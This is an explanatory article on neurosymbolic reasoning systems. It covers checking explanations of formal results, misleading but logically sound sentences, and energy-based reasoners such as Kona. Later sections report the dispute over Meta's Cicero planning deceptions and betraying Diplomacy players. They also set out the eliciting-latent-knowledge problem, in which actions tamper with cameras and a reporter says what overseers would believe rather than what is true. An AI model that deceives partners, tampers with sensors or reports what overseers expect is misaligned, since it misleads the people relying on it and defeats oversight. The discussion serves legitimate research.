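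Rules can produce much longer texts than this. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) describes programs that translate formal logic into the mixture of words and symbols found in mathematics textbooks. Like a compiler, such a program has rules for every expression of the formal language, so it can put any formula or proof into words. The paper reports the criticism that these tools' output is "rigid and not natural-language-like", and argues that a good system should offer varied, fluent phrasing.

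Language models are the alternative for long texts. In *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025) had language models put each step of a Lean proof into words and then summarize the steps. They judge the results readable and accurate. However, Lean's kernel has checked only the proof, not the sentences describing it.

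A developer can combine the methods by printing the conclusion and letting a language model write the explanation underneath. The explanation then needs its own check, because Ana could otherwise read a correct conclusion followed by a paragraph that contradicts it.

### Comparing a summary with the exact result

An explanation is harder to check than a conclusion because it contains many claims, and a useful one leaves things out. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents a way to measure how much is lost when its tool, PolicySummarizer, summarizes the rules for who may open which files in cloud storage.

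In their example, a musician wants to make certain songs and lyrics public. The policy has one statement that allows access to everything and another that denies access to everything except two groups of files. PolicySummarizer handles it as follows:

1. It translates the policy into formulas and builds an automaton, a simple abstract machine that accepts exactly the file names the policy makes accessible.
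2. It converts the automaton into a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. For this policy the pattern is exact but has over 4,000 characters.
3. A language model simplifies the pattern to `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, where `.*` stands for any characters and `|` means "or".
4. A program counts the file names that each pattern covers and computes their similarity. If the score is below a threshold that the user has chosen, the tool returns the exact pattern.

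The summary is therefore a short pattern and not an English sentence, which is what makes an exact comparison possible. The similarity score is

J = (names covered by both patterns) / (names covered by at least one of them).

A score of 1 means the patterns cover the same names. The count includes every possible name up to a fixed length, which is 100 characters for Amazon's policies.

The average score over 746 policies from Amazon, Microsoft and Google was 0.93. The simplified pattern matched the exact one perfectly for 689 of them and had practically no overlap with it for 34. The threshold easily catches failures that large.

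Smaller errors can be more dangerous, because the score counts possible names without weighting them by importance. Suppose the language model dropped the lyrics and wrote only `mp3s/A1/.*mp3`. The folder name "lyrics" is two characters longer than "mp3s", so a lyrics file has two fewer characters left for the rest of its name. With 95 printable characters to choose from, there are about 95² (roughly 9,000) times as many possible song names as lyrics names. The summary would omit half of what the musician published and still score about 0.9999. A threshold of exactly 1, which Vatsa and colleagues advise for reviews where mistakes have serious consequences, would catch this error.

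PolicySummarizer was also tested with 41 graduate students and software engineers. In the hardest task, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access, and had to list any files that had become accessible or inaccessible. Only 16 of the 41 (39%) recognized that no access had been removed when they read the policies in their original format, compared with 38 (93%) when they used PolicySummarizer. In another task, the share who could list everything a policy exposed rose from 61% to 100% with the tool.

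Every participant worked with the original format first, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same policies twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have brought at most 28 or 29 participants to the right answer on the hardest question. On that question, participants benefited from an exact comparison they could read at a glance, and the language model probably contributed little. When two policies allow the same access, the set of differences is empty, and the procedure stops before it uses a language model to simplify anything.

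The same study shows that a model can explain an access policy clearly and consistently without having worked out what the policy permits. When a reasoning model rebuilt a policy from its own explanation and explained the new version, the two explanations scored between 91% and 96% on a measure of similar meaning. But when the models had to predict whether a policy would allow particular requests, they were right only 59% to 68% of the time, on a test where guessing would get half right. These models are now old and newer ones may predict better, but developers still need to check fluent explanations.

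### Rebuilding the certificate from its explanation

Most users want sentences, which a program cannot compare directly with a formal object. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, check the explanation by translating it back. One small neural network explains a certificate in English, a second network rebuilds the certificate from the English alone, and a conventional program compares the two certificates. The original certificate has already been shown to be correct, so any difference must come from the explanation or from the network that reads it. Translation tests that use a similar round trip start from a formula that may be wrong.

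The certificates concern financial procedures. A certificate might record that a process can go from KYCVerification (checking a customer's identity) to SanctionsScreening and then to CollateralCheck. If the explanation reversed the last two steps, the second network should rebuild a different path and the comparison would fail. The first network can copy the step names from the certificate, which prevents most misspelled or invented names.

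Rodriguez and colleagues count an explanation as sound if every fact in the rebuilt certificate is also in the original. They measure omissions separately, as coverage, because a readable explanation of a long path may reasonably skip some steps. On 420 test certificates, 90.0% of the explanations were sound. They also tried all 16 pairings of four general language models as writer and reader. The best pairing, which used Claude Opus 4.5 for both, reached 76.1%.

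That comparison favours the small networks, because their 90.0% comes from a system that could choose among 37 settings for generating text. With a single setting they reached only 61.7%, below the language models. For the certificates that were harder to word, the system tried all 37 settings and kept the explanation from which the second network recovered the most facts. The second network thus helped to select the explanations that it then helped to grade. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models could also write many candidates and keep the best, but object that this would be slow and expensive.

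The score depends on how well the second network reads, and that network made mistakes on 3.6% of correct reference explanations. The researchers therefore describe 90.0% as a lower bound on the true share of faithful explanations. The bound would hold if all the mistakes were false alarms, but the network could also misread a wrong sentence in a way that happens to restore the original certificate. The researchers concede they can't fully exclude this.

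Another danger is that the two networks develop a private code, in which the text carries information a human reader would miss. To test for this, Rodriguez and colleagues altered the explanations before passing them to the second network. Shuffling the words reduced the share of sound results from 61.7% to 6.2%, and swapping two step names reduced it to 17.1%. The second network evidently relies on the words and their order, as a person would.

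Of the 42 explanations that failed, 20 assigned a step to the wrong part of the argument, 14 left out steps in a way that changed the rebuilt certificate, and 8 misdescribed its structure, for instance by presenting a repeating cycle as a path leading up to one. All the training texts came from 48 templates. When the researchers held out one template for each type of certificate during training and tested the networks on the held-out templates, soundness fell to 82.4%. The method covers a single domain with 207 named steps, and the researchers did not formally test whether people understood the explanations correctly.

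### True sentences that mislead

Both of these checks compare what a text states with a formal result, but readers also draw conclusions from what a text does not state. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a system that accepts every logically sound sentence will therefore accept misleading ones.

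Suppose a fact-checking system has one verified premise:

- Tariffs for France will go up 10%.

It then has to check this claim:

- Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%.

The claim follows from the premise because "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so a solver returns "follows". But people who hear "A or B" normally take both to be possible. They will conclude that other European countries may face higher tariffs, which nothing in the premise supports.

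If the system has no information about other countries, it cannot rule out a tariff on them, so this inference is unsupported but not clearly false. A stronger objection is that the sentence also suggests the speaker does not know which countries will be affected, which is false because the premise names France.

Chan and colleagues focus mainly on claims that someone else has written, since a solver is unlikely to add "or some other European countries" unprompted. Their argument therefore applies directly to services like AWS's, which check a chatbot's draft. A misleading draft can still follow logically from the policy, in which case the service marks it VALID.

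### When readers hear "if" as "only if"

The same problem arises with Ana's policy, even with ordinary wording. The correct answer was that she may take leave if she is not on probation. Many readers will infer that she may not take leave if she is on probation, but this does not follow from the formula.

Linguists call this inference conditional perfection. *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel, 2001) traces the first description of it to Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky in 1971. Their example was a promise of five dollars for mowing the lawn. Most people take this to mean that they will get no money if they don't mow, although the sentence doesn't exclude other ways of earning it.

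Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how common the inference is. They told 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish, for example, that Mary had said Paul would get €50 if he mowed a lawn, and that the lawn had not been mowed. They then asked whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. On average, people gave the "only if" answer, which here is "no", more than 88% of the time.

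Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, suggest that conditional permissions like Ana's may trigger a particularly strong form of the inference, though their own experiments did not test permissions. They discuss a sentence that allows people to take a seat if they are disabled or over 70. Readers assume that the list is complete because they would expect the speaker to have mentioned any other group with a right to sit there.

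A second condition can cancel the inference. In an example from *Processing Attenuating NPIs in Indicative and Counterfactual Conditionals*, a speaker promises $5 for mowing the lawn and then adds that cleaning the garage will also earn $5. General knowledge can also prevent the inference, which is why people don't conclude from "If you drink coffee, your heart rate may go up" that only coffee has this effect.

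Ana has no such knowledge of her company's policy, so the assistant should address the inference directly. If the rule has the two-way arrow, the assistant can truthfully add "If you are on probation, you may not." If the company has left open other grounds for leave, the assistant can add "This rule does not settle whether employees on probation can take leave."

### Checking what a sentence implies

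The idea that a system should anticipate its readers' inferences is older than language models. In the 1980s, Joshi, Webber and Weischedel argued in *Preventing False Inferences* that a system must change or add to an answer, even a truthful and informative one, if it has reason to believe that the answer will lead the user to a conclusion the system knows to be false. Chan and colleagues set a stricter standard, because they also object to conclusions that merely lack support.

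In a proposed method called claim expansion, a language model lists the conclusions that people are likely to draw from a sentence, including those that don't follow logically. The solver tests each conclusion, and the sentence's score is the share that the solver can derive. In the tariff example, the language model would list the possible increase for other countries, the solver would fail to derive it, and the score would drop.

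Chan and colleagues report no experiment testing their proposal, and they acknowledge that the language model may invent irrelevant inferences or reproduce social prejudices. The score can also hide a serious error. If a model lists nine harmless inferences and one that would make an employee lose her leave, the sentence still scores 90%. A developer would learn more from the failed inference, which also shows what the answer needs to clarify.

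A system may be able to predict conditional perfection without a language model. Whenever a program prints "if A, then B", it can use the solver to check whether "if not A, then not B" also follows. With the one-way rule for Ana's policy, the solver returns "undetermined", so the program should add the clarifying sentence. Inferences that follow no such pattern still require some model of how people read.

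Claim expansion depends on predicting how most people will interpret a sentence, and it is uncertain how well language models can do this. In late 2025, Morosi and colleagues tested 25 models on sentences containing "if". Twelve of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interpreted "if" literally. Another eight read every "if" as "if and only if", even in "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where people more often take the pizza to be there whether or not John is hungry. But the questions asked what was true based on a speaker's statement, not how most people would interpret it, so a model that answered literally may still be able to predict that most people would not.

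### Objections to the argument

Chan and colleagues answer the objection that a developer could keep logical soundness and add another test. They reply that requiring a claim to pass both tests would exclude reasonable statements. For example, people readily infer from "It is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates" that the Fed may not raise them, although this doesn't follow in standard logic. Rejecting a claim only when it fails both tests would let the misleading tariff sentence through.

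This reply is reasonable for a fact-checker, which has to judge other people's sentences as they stand. It is much weaker for a system that reports its own verdicts, because that system can choose its words. It can refuse to assert anything unsound and also reword any sound sentence that would mislead. Claim expansion is itself an additional test, though it tests what a sentence implies rather than the sentence itself.

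Another objection is that people who want to deceive will use simple false statements, not compound ones with "or" and "if". Chan and colleagues reply that automated systems could learn to write technically true compound claims that pass a logical filter. This is plausible, but they give no example of it happening. A stronger reply would be that compound sentences can mislead people even when nobody intends them to, as the rule about parental leave does. Their own examples show that official announcements and news reports often contain such sentences.

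Chan and colleagues argue that many users, given the solver's derivation to judge for themselves, would not read it or would not notice the problem, and that having a language model read it for them would bring back the original question of reliability. Consistent with this, the students who used LeanSide tended to pass over the steps marked green. Even a careful reader would find no error in the derivation behind Ana's answer, because every step in it is valid and the reader adds the unsupported step, from "if" to "only if".

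## When the reasoning core is itself a trained model

Unlike a solver, a neural network doesn't produce a derivation that people can check step by step. A trained reasoning core can therefore be fully separate from language and still lack a soundness proof, a certificate or premises that a person can read.

Suppose Ana's company trains a small network on its past leave decisions instead of writing the policy in logic. The interface passes on her 14 months of employment and her probation status, and the network returns "leave" or "no leave". If nearly everyone in the old records who had worked 12 months was also off probation, the network may have learned to ignore probation. It would still score well on similar records, and an engineer could not find the missing condition by reading the network's weights. Lowering the requirement from 12 months to 6 would mean retraining the network on decisions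 made under the new rule, which don't exist yet. The network can return the wrong verdict even when its inputs are correct, which a sound solver with the correct policy would not do, so this step now has an error rate, like the two language steps.

### Reasoning as a search for low energy

Some trained cores score candidate answers. An energy-based model gives each candidate a number, called its energy, which should be low if the candidate fits the problem and high if it doesn't. The system reasons by changing the candidate to make its energy as low as possible.

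A tiny puzzle shows how this works. Each row and column of a 2×2 grid must contain a 1 and a 2, and the top left cell is already a 1. The only solution has 1, 2 in the top row and 2, 1 in the bottom row. To allow gradual changes, a program can represent each cell by a number from 0 (definitely a 1) to 1 (definitely a 2). Call the top cells a and b and the bottom cells c and d, so that a = 0. A row or column with one digit of each kind adds up to 1, so a suitable energy is

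E = (a + b − 1)² + (c + d − 1)² + (a + c − 1)² + (b + d − 1)²

The program starts with the three empty cells at 0.5. At each step it calculates how steeply the energy rises with each cell's value (the gradient) and moves that value in the opposite direction, here by a quarter of the slope.

| Step | b | c | d | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
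| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

From step 2 on, rounding each cell gives the correct grid. The separate terms also show where a candidate fails. At the start, the top row and the left column contribute 0.25 each and the other two terms contribute nothing, so the program changes b and c but not d.

Without the clue, the same formula gives an energy of 0 when all four cells are at 0.5, because every row and column adds up to 1. The program would stop there immediately, although no cell contains a digit. A person can find this flaw by reading the formula, but in a trained model a network computes the energy, so there is no short formula to read.

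Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, describe a trained version. Their network doesn't score the grid directly. It scores a latent state z, a long list of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning, and a decoder turns the state into a grid. For a puzzle x, each step changes the state by

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − α∇E(zₜ; x),

where ∇E is the gradient and α sets the size of the step. The full method also adds some random noise and keeps the state within bounds. The program stops when the gradient is nearly zero.

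The researchers trained the network on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and rearranged versions of them that were still valid. With only 1.8 million parameters, the network solved 99.4% of 422,786 test puzzles in a single attempt. With five attempts per puzzle, keeping the one with the lowest energy, it solved 99.9%. When the researchers replaced the energy with a network that learned the updates directly, single-attempt accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%, so much of the accuracy evidently came from the energy.

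Even 99.9% accuracy leaves about 400 puzzles unsolved. Chen and colleagues warn that the state can settle, as the blank 2×2 grid does, in a spurious minimum, a low point of the energy that doesn't correspond to a solution. Part of their training discourages the network from settling on wrong answers, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Without that part, accuracy dropped to 45%. On a set of large mazes, where the task is to find one particular shortest path, the network got 87.4% right in a single attempt.

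### Kona's design and its Sudoku results

Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, announced Kona, an energy-based reasoning core, in January 2026. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the company's technical research board, said in the announcement that true reasoning should be an optimization problem.

Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) assigns the reasoning to Kona and uses language models to coordinate the work and translate to and from ordinary language. Kona produces a complete line of reasoning at once, as lists of numbers instead of words, and can revise any part of it. A language model writes from left to right, so correcting an early step usually means rewriting what follows. Kona's energy function scores partial solutions as well as finished ones, and the company says this lets the system predict which constraint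 is broken and which step broke it.

The company's main published evidence for Kona is a public Sudoku demonstration. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) gives the results after about a week:

| | Kona | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 96.2% | 2% together; 6.9% for the best, GPT-5.2 |
| Time | 313 milliseconds on average | up to 90 seconds |
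| Cost | about $4 for nearly 13,000 solved puzzles | about $11,000 for the demonstration |

The other language models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. None of the models could run code. The company said that the language models would otherwise write a search program in Python, and the test would then measure their coding rather than their reasoning. The restriction is fair if the question is what a language model can do alone. But it excluded the design that competes with Kona, in which a language model writes the constraints and a program does the search.

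Kong and colleagues report that Tdoku, a conventional Sudoku program, solves the hardest puzzles in about 42 millionths of a second. It returns only grids that satisfy every constraint. Kona's average time is over 7,000 times as long, though the puzzles and computers differed.

Kona had also learned Sudoku specifically, while the company gave the language models no extra training on it. The company says that it didn't train Kona on solved puzzles, but that Kona learned "the constraint structure". It also says that in a separate experiment Kona learned the rules from solutions with half of the digits hidden. The results show that a specialized network can solve Sudoku quickly and cheaply, which Chen and colleagues' open method confirms. The results are weak evidence for the company's broader claim that language models have an inherent structural limitation, particularly since newer models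 have replaced all five that the company tested.

The company also argues that an architecture that can't handle Sudoku won't be able to supervise industrial control systems. Its own results count against judging a model by Sudoku alone. GPT-5.2 solved 6.9% of the puzzles, but it wrote proofs for nearly all of a large set of university competition problems when Logical Intelligence's other system directed it and a proof assistant checked its work.

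Logical Intelligence's product page, *Kona 1.0*, advertises "Certainty, Not Probability" and a system that "replaces trust with proof". A core that fails on 3.8% of Sudoku puzzles does not provide certainty by itself. An external checker like the one Kong and colleagues propose would catch those failures, but for a power grid it would work only if engineers had written the constraints in a form a program can check. Even then, the checker could not prove that a problem has no solution, which a complete solver can do.

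### Results that belong to Aleph

The company's other system, Aleph, does produce proofs, and Lean checks each one. Aleph is an orchestrator, a program that divides a problem into parts, sends them to other models and tools, and revises the plan when a part fails.

In December 2025 Logical Intelligence announced that Aleph had scored 76% on PutnamBench, a set of 672 formal problems from the William Lowell Putnam competition for university students. The company called this a strong signal in favour of energy-based models, but also said that Aleph was built on top of a language model. It later paired Aleph with GPT-5.2 and reported proofs for 668 of the 672 problems. The company said it kept Aleph separate from Kona so that it could develop the two independently. In May 2026 it announced top scores on PutnamBench and three other formal tests, and again credited Aleph.

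These results therefore support the design in which a language model proposes a proof and a sound checker tests it, but they are not evidence about energy-based reasoning. The two approaches could work together, since Lean would check a proof from Kona as strictly as one from GPT-5.2, and the company plans to combine them.

Aleph also found counterexamples showing that 15 of the 672 formal problem statements were false as written. It suggested corrections and proved the corrected versions, and the PutnamBench team verified this. The company says Aleph's proofs are subject to the usual condition that the Lean translation must express the intended constraints.

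### Cicero, a planner with a separate dialogue model

Meta's Cicero is older than Kona, but its developers documented the connection between the core and the language model much more fully. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders at the same time. An army or fleet often needs another player's support to succeed, and no promise is binding.

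Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), describe the system. It works as follows:

1. A trained model predicts each player's orders from the board and from their messages.
2. A planning algorithm adjusts the predictions by estimating which orders would benefit each player.
3. The planner chooses the orders that do best against those predictions. Cicero's own planned orders, together with the orders it would like from the player it is writing to, are called the intent.
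4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message based on the intent, the board and the conversation so far.
5. Filters discard bad messages.

Cicero recalculates its intent after every message it sends or receives, and plays the latest intent when the turn ends. The language model never issues orders, so it can't overrule the planner, but other players' messages influence the plan through the predictions.

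The adjustment in the second step balances what people usually do against what would pay off. In each round of the calculation, the predicted probability of an action a is proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose it after this conversation, Q(a) is its expected value, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose a player keeps a promise with probability 80% and attacks with probability 20%, and the values are 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the predicted chance of an attack rises to about 40%. With λ = 0.1, it exceeds 99.9%.

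To teach the language model to follow an intent, the researchers needed examples of messages paired with plans. They had almost 13 million messages from games between people, but no record of what the players were planning, and some players were lying. So they trained another model to infer the likely orders from a conversation, using only turns in which the players appeared truthful, and labelled every message with that model's inferences.

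The intent changes what Cicero writes. In one position, the language model asked France for support when England planned to move into Belgium, and offered France support when England planned to help France take Belgium. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of the unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that used the board but no intent.

One group of filters detected 83% of the nonsense in a small test. Another removed messages that made the planned orders seem less likely, and caught 65% of the messages that contradicted those orders. A third estimated how each message would affect the other players' moves, and removed messages that would make Cicero's plan less successful. For example, it might block a message telling a neighbour which territory Cicero was about to attack.

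Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022, against 82 people who had not been told they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which the researchers think helped hide its mistakes.

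### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that the planner controlled the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based each message on the orders Cicero intended to play because this maximized its honesty. They acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that Cicero was honest. They write that it "turned out to be an expert liar" that betrayed other players and planned deceptions in advance.

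The main example in The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* comes from Meta's game records. Cicero, playing France, approached Germany with a plan to trick England into leaving itself open to invasion. After agreeing with Germany to invade the North Sea, Cicero told England it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. The article contrasts this with Meta's claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

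A change of plan does not explain this case well, because Cicero made the arrangement with Germany before it gave England the assurance. The examples are selected, so they show that Cicero deceived people but not how often.

The two sides also use different standards. The developers ask whether a message matches the orders that Cicero plans when it sends the message. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others for some purpose other than the truth. A system can meet the first standard and still deceive by the second. An intent lists orders without their purpose, so an order to move a fleet into a sea is the same whether the fleet is there to protect a neighbour or to invade. A message about protection could therefore match the planned order even if the fleet is there to invade.

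The filter for strategic value makes Cicero more likely to conceal its attacks, even if nobody programmed it to. If Cicero plans to attack England, a candid message lets England prepare and lowers the value of the attack, so the filter tends to remove the message. A friendly message about something else is more likely to pass.

### When the plan changes after the message

A message that accurately and completely states the current plan can still turn out false by the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero promises Germany support and plans to give it. A minute later Italy makes a better offer, the planner recalculates, and Cicero orders its army elsewhere. The message was true when sent, but Germany needed to know what Cicero would do when the orders were revealed, and relied on a promise that the system had no obligation to keep.

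Some changes of plan are reasonable. In one of the researchers' examples, Cicero plays France and asks England whether it wants to end their fight. Cicero withdraws its fleet if England agrees, but attacks if England replies that it can't trust France. The offer is honest in both cases because it depends on England's answer.

Cicero's planner does give some weight to consistency with what it has told others. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

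u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected result and τ(a) is again the probability that a person would take that action after the conversation. But for Cicero's own moves λ is only 0.003. Suppose the conversation makes the promised action 90% likely and a betrayal 1% likely. The promise then earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln(90), or about 0.0135. If results are measured as shares of the total score, Cicero will break the promise for an expected gain of about 1.4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues used a larger λ to predict the other players, so the planner relied on other people's words more than it bound Cicero to its own.

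Tying speech to the plan at the moment of speaking therefore ensures, at best, that a message is sincere when sent, and the filter that enforces this misses about a third of contradictions. To make promises reliable, a developer could also store each one as a constraint on later planning, or have the system send a correction whenever its plan changes. The first option protects the listener better but makes the system easier to exploit, since others can break their side of a bargain while the system keeps its own. Cicero's planner provides little basis for accepting that risk, because it considers only how dialogue affects the current turn and ignores how a betrayal would affect trust later in the game.

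*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022) took the other approach with different Diplomacy agents, which negotiated joint plans as binding contracts through a simple protocol instead of English. It also studied agents that could mislead others about their future moves, and found that they gained much less from breaking agreements when other agents were ready to punish them for it.

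### A reporter that learns what people believe

Cicero's plan, called an intent, is a list of orders that anyone who knows the game can compare with the message. A latent state like those in Kona or in Chen and colleagues' network has no readable form, so an engineer cannot write a fixed sentence for each state, as they could for each of a solver's few verdicts. Another trained model has to put the state into words.

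Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why training such a model may fail. In their scenario, one network predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever has really happened. The network may represent the tampering internally even though its predictions don't show it.

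The standard example is a vault with a diamond in it. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on many simple cases by watching the video and supplying the answers. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers: a direct translator, which outputs what the predictor represents, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and outputs that.

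| What happened | Answer a person would give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| the diamond is safe and the camera works | safe | safe | safe |
| a thief took it and the camera works | gone | gone | gone |
| a thief took it and put a picture of it in front of the camera | safe | gone | safe |

Both reporters give the same answers in the first two rows, so training on those cases doesn't favor the honest one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about a language model that people reward for answers they consider true. Adding cases like the third row would be worse, because the people supplying the answers would be fooled and would mark the direct translator wrong.

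More careful labelling helps only as far as people can discover the truth. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the central difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. The two models may use different concepts, so what the core represents may have no simple equivalent in English.

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses a group of proposals that start from the observation that a human simulator ignores much of what the predictor represents. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers change more when the predictor's state changes. The centre's counterexample is a reporter that uses the state only as a source of random numbers. It uses these numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video, then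 describes that world. Its answers change with the state, but they contain only what a person could have concluded. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the state, this reporter will also be simpler than an honest one, so a preference for simple reporters won't exclude it.

These arguments are about what training permits and don't show how often real reporters behave this way. The 2026 work on trained cores and explanations mostly covers easier cases. Chen and colleagues' decoder learned from correct Sudoku solutions rather than people's opinions, and anyone can check the grid it produces. Rodriguez and colleagues could test their explanations of financial procedures because each one came with a formal certificate to compare it against.

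The difficulty would be most serious in the uses that Logical Intelligence proposes for Kona, such as energy infrastructure. Suppose a core recommends a setting for a power grid, and an operator asks whether any line could overload. If engineers trained the reporter by approving answers that matched their own judgment, the reporter may answer "no" whenever an engineer would, even when the core's latent state represents an overload that the engineer would miss. Separating the core from the language model does not prevent this, because the reporter learned what to say from the engineers. A conventional simulation of the grid could test that answer without relying on either network, provided that it models the part of the grid where the overload would occur.

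## Testing the interface and the reasoner separately

If the operator of that power grid gets a wrong answer about an overload, the core may have made a bad prediction, or the reporter may have misdescribed a good one. In Ana's assistant, the fault could be in the translator, the solver or the narrator, and each needs a different repair. A developer who sees only the final answers can't tell which one to work on.

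### What each measure leaves out

Researchers use several measures to narrow this down:

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Execution rate | questions for which the formula runs in the solver | whether the formula matches the text |
| Accuracy among running formulas | right answers, out of the questions whose formula ran | right answers from wrong formulas |
| Equivalence to a reference | formulas logically equivalent to one that an expert wrote | other reasonable readings, and mistakes in the reference |
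| Selective accuracy and coverage | right answers among those given, and the share of questions answered | right answers from wrong formulas |
| Agreement between conclusion and verdict | answers whose conclusion is the one the verdict implies | every error made before the verdict |

Few studies report the last one. Huang and Deng point out that the experiments on Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM scored only the final answers, on the assumption that the wording was right.

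*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first two measures. Their product is the overall accuracy when the system has no fallback. On AR-LSAT, the law school test, only 32.6% of Logic-LM's formulas ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The solver therefore answered 19.6% of the questions correctly, and most of the rest failed because their formulas did not run.

Their own system has a language model draft up to 20 plans in ordinary language and write a program from each. Each question has exactly one correct option, so the system discards any program that allows none or more than one. It then chooses an answer by a vote among the remaining programs. With GPT-4 and 20 plans, discarding these programs raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%.

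The filter also changes what "execution rate" means, because Ni and colleagues then count only the programs that survive it. With GPT-4o and a single program per question, the rate was 44.6%, and 89.4% of the surviving programs were right. In another of their tests, apparently without the filter, 97.4% of the programs ran and 46.9% of those were right. The filter reduced coverage but raised accuracy among the surviving programs, so the lower execution rate doesn't show that the model had trouble writing valid code.

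That second test also varied how many times the model could repair a program that failed to run. Allowing two repairs instead of none raised both the execution rate and overall accuracy. Allowing a third made one more program run, but the number of right answers fell from 105 to 84 out of 230. Ni and colleagues infer that repairs can make a program run without making it correct. This is plausible, and *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) mentions an earlier study with the same pattern. But it can't explain a drop of 21 answers, because the third repair applies only to the six programs that still failed after two. Most of the drop must be chance variation between runs. A developer who compared two versions of a system on one run each could easily mistake a difference of this size for progress.

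### Right answers from wrong formulas

If Ana is off probation, a translation that omits the probation condition still gives the right answer for her, and a test that scores only answers counts it as a success. Suppose, as a rough model, that a share s of the formulas are correct and that each wrong formula yields one of five options at random. Accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/5, so a score of 60% means that only half of the formulas are correct. With two options, the same score would mean that only 20% are. The answers from wrong formulas aren't actually random, but some will be right by luck in any multiple-choice test.

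*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless measures "semantic errors" by comparing the solver's output with the correct answer, so it counts none of these cases. Scoring by answers can even reward unfaithful reasoning. In the legal tests of *Know Your Limits*, language models scored higher than solvers partly because they used assumptions that weren't in the contracts. The solver had only the stated premises, so it returned "Neutral", which was marked wrong.

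The remedy is to score the formula as well as the answer. For LeanSide, Guo and colleagues had experts record separately whether the system judged a student's step correctly and whether the Lean version preserved what the student wrote.

### Comparing formulas with a reference

Experts are expensive, so most tests compare each formula with one that somebody wrote in advance. This works only if the reference is right. Brunello and colleagues found wrong formulas in about 42% of the entries they checked in both FOLIO and MALLS, and wrong answer labels in 8.4% of the FOLIO entries. They scored three language models against the original FOLIO formulas and then against corrected ones, each time supplying the matching list of predicates:

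| Model | Original references | Corrected references |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% |

The original references made the three models look almost equally good. With the corrected references, Gemma leads by nearly 13 points. Its score rises further, to 82.7%, when the test includes only unambiguous sentences, because scoring against a single reference counts every other defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence as wrong.

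Some studies measure how similar the two formulas look instead of testing whether they are equivalent. *Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) shows why this misleads. One FOLIO sentence reads "Holding companies hold several companies", and a faulty translation states that every holding company holds *every* company. This translation scores 0.76, 0.87 and 0.94 out of 1 on three common similarity measures because it differs from the reference by little more than one quantifier.

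Their alternative, SIV, uses a theorem prover to test the translation against two lists of statements. The reference implies every statement on one list, so a correct translation must imply them too. The statements on the other list are stronger than the reference or contradict it, so a correct translation must imply none of them. If P is the length of the first list, T the number of its statements that the translation implies, and W the number of statements it wrongly implies from the other list, then

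score = 2T / (T + P + W).

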